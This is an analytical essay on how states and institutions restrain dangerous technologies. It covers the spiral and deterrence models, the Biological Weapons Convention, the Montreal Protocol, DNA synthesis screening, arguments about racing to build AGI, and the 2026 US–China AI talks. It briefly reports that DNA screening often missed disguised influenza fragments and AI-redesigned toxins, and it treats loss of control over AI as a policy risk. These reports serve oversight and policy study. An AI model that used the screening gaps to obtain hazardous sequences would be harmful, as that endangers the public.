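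Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of answering a threat with emergency powers that outlast it. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the act still underpins much of its surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. That is only a correlation, and badly prepared governments may be quicker to declare emergencies.

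No country has tried watching everyone all the time, so the American record on terrorism tells us little about such a system. The objection about who would run it is stronger, because a government that could watch all its citizens would have ordinary political reasons to use that power against its opponents. The system would therefore tempt even leaders who are not unusually malicious.

Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies from being developed at all. Their example is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such techniques, and research on them seems to have declined. The case is encouraging but easy, because weather modification had not proved very useful as a weapon. Bostrom also favors abandoning some technologies, including a laser method of enriching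 uranium that would make bombs easier to build. He disagrees with Cremer and Kemp mainly about whether abandoning technologies can be enough, and what to do once a dangerous one has spread.

### Frightened rivals and aggressors

Between states, the right remedy depends on what the other side wants. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes two opposite ways states misjudge each other. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and responds with threats that confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight, partly because it sees their concessions as a sign of weakness. Concessions therefore calm a frightened rival but embolden an aggressor, which threats would restrain.

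Jervis observes that people who argue about the spiral and deterrence models usually disagree about a particular state's intentions rather than about the theory. Historians associate the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, but neither fits its war exactly. Jervis thinks Hitler would have fought even if he had judged his opponents correctly. Hostility can also grow without a spiral. The United States and Japan threatened each other more and more during the 1930s because their aims in China really were incompatible.

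MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on an earlier book by Jervis, lists conditions that make concessions more dangerous: the rival is an aggressor and knows it, its demands are illegitimate, it is strong, or the concession makes it better able to take more. By the last condition, giving a rival advanced weapons is riskier than letting it inspect one's own weapons.

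### Choosing without knowing the rival's intentions

An example with invented losses shows how a government might choose between agreement and confrontation when it cannot tell whether its rival is frightened or aggressive. An agreement leads to small losses if the rival is frightened, but an aggressor would cheat and gain a dangerous lead. Confrontation would contain an aggressor with small losses, but it would drive a frightened rival into an arms race.

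| | Loss if the rival is frightened | Loss if the rival is an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | 10 | 100 |
| **Confrontation** | 60 | 10 |
| **Agreement with verification** | 10 | 40 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is merely frightened, an unverified agreement has an expected loss of 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 90*p*. Confrontation has an expected loss of 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 50*p*. Agreement is better when *p* exceeds 90/140, or about 64 percent.

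Verification lets the government discover cheating early and respond, so the loss from a deal with an aggressor falls from 100 to 40. The expected loss from agreement becomes 40 − 30*p*, which is lower than the expected loss from confrontation once *p* exceeds 37.5 percent. At even odds, verification reduces the expected loss from agreement from 55 to 25, compared with 35 for confrontation. Agreement with verification also has the smallest worst-case loss of the three policies, 40 rather than 60 or 100, which fits Jervis's advice that states choose policies that will not fail disastrously if they have misjudged their rival.

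Inspections can also expose military or commercial secrets. If that added 5 to the loss in both cases, the threshold would rise from 37.5 to about 44 percent.

People can also disagree about the losses. Jervis cites an argument by Richard Perle, an American defense official in the 1980s, that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because being wrong would only waste money. In the example, this means replacing the 60 with a much smaller number. With 15, an unverified agreement would be worthwhile only if the rival were at least about 95 percent likely to be frightened. But the spiral model implies that the loss would be much more than money, because the build-up would make the Soviets more dangerous.

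Jervis believes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because they do not notice how threatening they look to others. This is a reason to raise one's estimate of *p*, but not to assume the best of everyone. In the 1930s, many British leaders believed that Germany was hostile mainly because it feared encirclement.

Verification can make an agreement worthwhile without changing either side's opinion of the other. Acemoglu and a co-author (2023) distinguish mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which comes from observing its actions imperfectly. Inspectors can reduce misperception by counting missiles, but they cannot see what a government plans to do in ten years.

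### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet program

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to establish a large program based on powerful new biotechnologies. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

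The Soviet Union, and then Russia, violated the convention for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military sites and a network of almost 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the full size of the program only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

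The Soviet Union looks like the aggressor of the deterrence model, which signs an agreement and cheats, but it also acted out of fear. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the program by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was secretly doing the same. Inspections that covered American laboratories too might therefore have removed one motive for Soviet cheating, as well as making it harder. They probably would not have ended the program, because the promise of new biotechnology was another motive. A rival can evidently be both frightened and aggressive, so choosing just one of Jervis's models would leave out part of the explanation.

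The United States could accept an unverified treaty because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. In terms of the example, its loss from being cheated was well below 100. The loss would be higher if the weapon gave the cheater a decisive advantage, or if it could escape and kill people everywhere.

Later governments did not add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put trade secrets and defensive research at risk. In December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told member states that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about whether Russia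 has dismantled the biological weapons program it inherited from the Soviet Union.

Inspection would be difficult even with political support, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The threats also vary widely. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover attacks on agriculture and equipment, as well as risks involving AI.

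The convention may still have done some good. Guterres credits it with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years, although we cannot know what would have happened without it. Once the defectors had revealed the program, the convention also gave Western governments a legal basis for demanding an end to it. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation and ordered the program to stop.

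### The Montreal Protocol and the CFC-11 that should not have been there

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It made free riding unattractive by restricting members' trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out and, from 1991, by providing a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. One of the banned chemicals was CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and nearly all of its production was supposed to end by 2010.

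In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was probably still making CFC-11. Their measurements at remote stations showed that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. This implied that yearly emissions had grown by about 13,000 metric tons, or roughly a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those leaks could not easily explain such an increase. Differences in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres, along with other pollutants in the air reaching Hawaii, suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

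The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and people at 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tons of the annual increase, around half of the total, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

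The foam makers were not unusually malicious; they wanted a cheaper ingredient, and their competitors had the same reason to buy it. An agreement among governments had removed much of the incentive for countries to cheat, but companies still had one, so national authorities had to enforce the ban against them. They could do this without watching the whole population, because making the gas in quantity took identifiable factories.

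The official production figures had not revealed the cheating because they came from the governments. Independent scientists found it because CFC-11 has no significant natural source and stays in the air for about fifty years, so a large producer cannot hide its emissions indefinitely. It still took them more than five years. A secret biological weapons plant releases nothing comparable unless it has an accident, as happened at Sverdlovsk. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two treaties, although affordable substitutes for CFC-11 also helped.

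### Screening orders for DNA

Companies around the world make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical molecule. A company can compare each order with a database of hazardous sequences and check who is buying, to keep malicious customers from getting dangerous viruses and toxins.

Competition weakens this control. Screening costs money and delays orders, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the company and its customers. A company that screens carefully may also lose business to a cheaper one. In 2009 leading companies responded by forming the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening standard and say they have about 80 percent of the world's capacity. But the standard is voluntary, and attackers can look for a seller that does not follow it, so it stops fewer than 80 percent of them.

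Screening can also fail when companies attempt it. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. A rule that requires companies to screen but doesn't test how well they do it could therefore give false confidence.

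In 2024 the US government adopted a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. This gave companies a commercial reason to screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework within 90 days and provide for its enforcement, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory, and a US Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would have required it of sellers generally. A legal duty on all sellers suits the problem better than a condition on public funding, because it protects careful companies from being undercut by those that don't screen. Sellers in countries without such a law would still be a danger.

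Bostrom goes further and suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, and that customers not be able to buy their own synthesis machines. Fewer providers would be easier to inspect and would have less reason to cut corners. But they could also charge more, and a failure at any one of them would matter more.

### When one remedy weakens another

Secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from malicious actors, but rivals need information to trust each other. Jervis suggests that even successful Soviet spying might have benefited both sides, if it gave Moscow convincing evidence that American motives were defensive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) identifies a similar conflict in proposals for countries to restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Security at each project would have to keep terrorists out while still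 letting rival governments see what was happening and interfere.

The Montreal measurements avoided this conflict almost entirely, because an air sample shows how much gas people have emitted without revealing any factory's trade secrets. Biological and AI laboratories are harder to inspect this way, since evidence of what they are doing may also show others how to do it.

Control by a few people reduces the number of possible attackers but gives those few more power to abuse. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rated four possible approaches to advanced AI by the risks that would remain under each.

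| Approach | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt development worldwide, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project that races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate a national project about as highly as a halt for keeping the technology from terrorists, but worse than private development on war and lasting tyranny. The ratings are their own judgments, and they favor a halt. They acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement, which the risk columns do not capture. Still, the table illustrates how an approach that reduces misuse can make other risks worse.

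Technical progress does not remove the conflict, because an obedient AI system would also obey a would-be dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that some safety methods could in principle avoid helping such people, but that many current ones plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. A company or government that controls an obedient system may start without bad intentions, guarding the technology against criminals, and later find the same control useful against competitors or political opponents.

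### Winning a race to keep bad actors from winning

People who argue for racing to build powerful AI usually treat the rival as a malicious actor, or something close to one. They reason that if the technology would let its owner dominate everyone else, a country with good intentions should get it before one with bad intentions does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task.

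Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, national security depends on who controls it, and some other actor is racing or likely to race. They argue that racing is a bad choice even for a selfish country. The table shows their illustrative payoffs for one country and how they change these payoffs during the argument.

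| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The payoff for a mutual race falls because haste increases several dangers, including preventive war, misuse and loss of control. Making AI obey its designers would directly address only loss of control. If racing doubled the speed of progress, safety researchers would also have half as long to study systems at each level of ability. The payoff for racing alone falls because a small lead might not bring dominance. A rival could steal the leading model, sabotage the project or attack a data center before the leader secured its advantage.

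They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the revised numbers give little support for this. Racing now does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3), and still does better if the rival races (1 against 0). So if its choice had no effect on the rival, a country that saw any chance of the rival racing would still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's choice to race does have an effect, because it persuades the rival to race too. Suppose the rival will race with probability *r* if the country races and *h* if it holds back. The country's average payoff is then 3 − 2*r* from racing and 3 − 3*h* from holding back, so holding back is better if *h* is less than two thirds of *r*. If the rival would respond to racing by racing with 90 percent probability, restraint would have to reduce that to below 60 percent. They warn that only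 the order of their payoffs matters, so the two-thirds figure is illustrative. But it shows that the two sides need to argue about how far restraint would change the rival's behavior.

A frightened rival might well respond to restraint, but an aggressor would take advantage of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and in July 2025 they denied that an AGI race was under way, citing low government investment and the movement of staff between countries. That denial is harder to maintain after the July 2026 letter from employees of leading AI companies, although pressure among companies differs from a race between governments.

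They also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to a decisive lead. This could buy time, but as projects became better protected against hackers, governments might have only missiles left to threaten with. Deterrence would also do little to stop improvements in methods that don't need a giant data center. They therefore prefer international rules with verification and penalties for violations. The case for racing is stronger if a rival is determined to dominate others and nobody can devise inspections that would reveal it. Even then, beating the rival would not guarantee that the winner kept control of its AI or resisted abusing it.

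### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss such rules. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control."

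US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

The incident channel may be the most immediately useful of these steps. If one country's AI system malfunctioned and broke into the other's networks, a quick explanation could keep the other government from mistaking the failure for an attack. The explanation would need supporting evidence, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim a malfunction.

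The promise about military decisions would be much harder to verify. An inspector could see a human operator at a console, but an army could later change the software to act alone, or give the operator too little time to disagree. Large AI training projects are easier to observe because they need many thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. A limit on such projects could therefore begin with counting chips and measuring power use at declared sites. Barnett and Scher caution that training may not always require so many chips, which would make inspections less informative.

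Neither government has yet made a public offer that would clearly distinguish a frightened rival from an aggressor. Both can endorse human control without giving anything up. In November, the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning that AI might threaten human survival, but that is also only a statement. A government would be more convincing if it offered to open some of its data centers to inspectors on the condition that the other side did the same. Refusing would not prove aggression, since a government might be protecting military secrets, but a counteroffer of less intrusive checks would suggest that it wanted an agreement.
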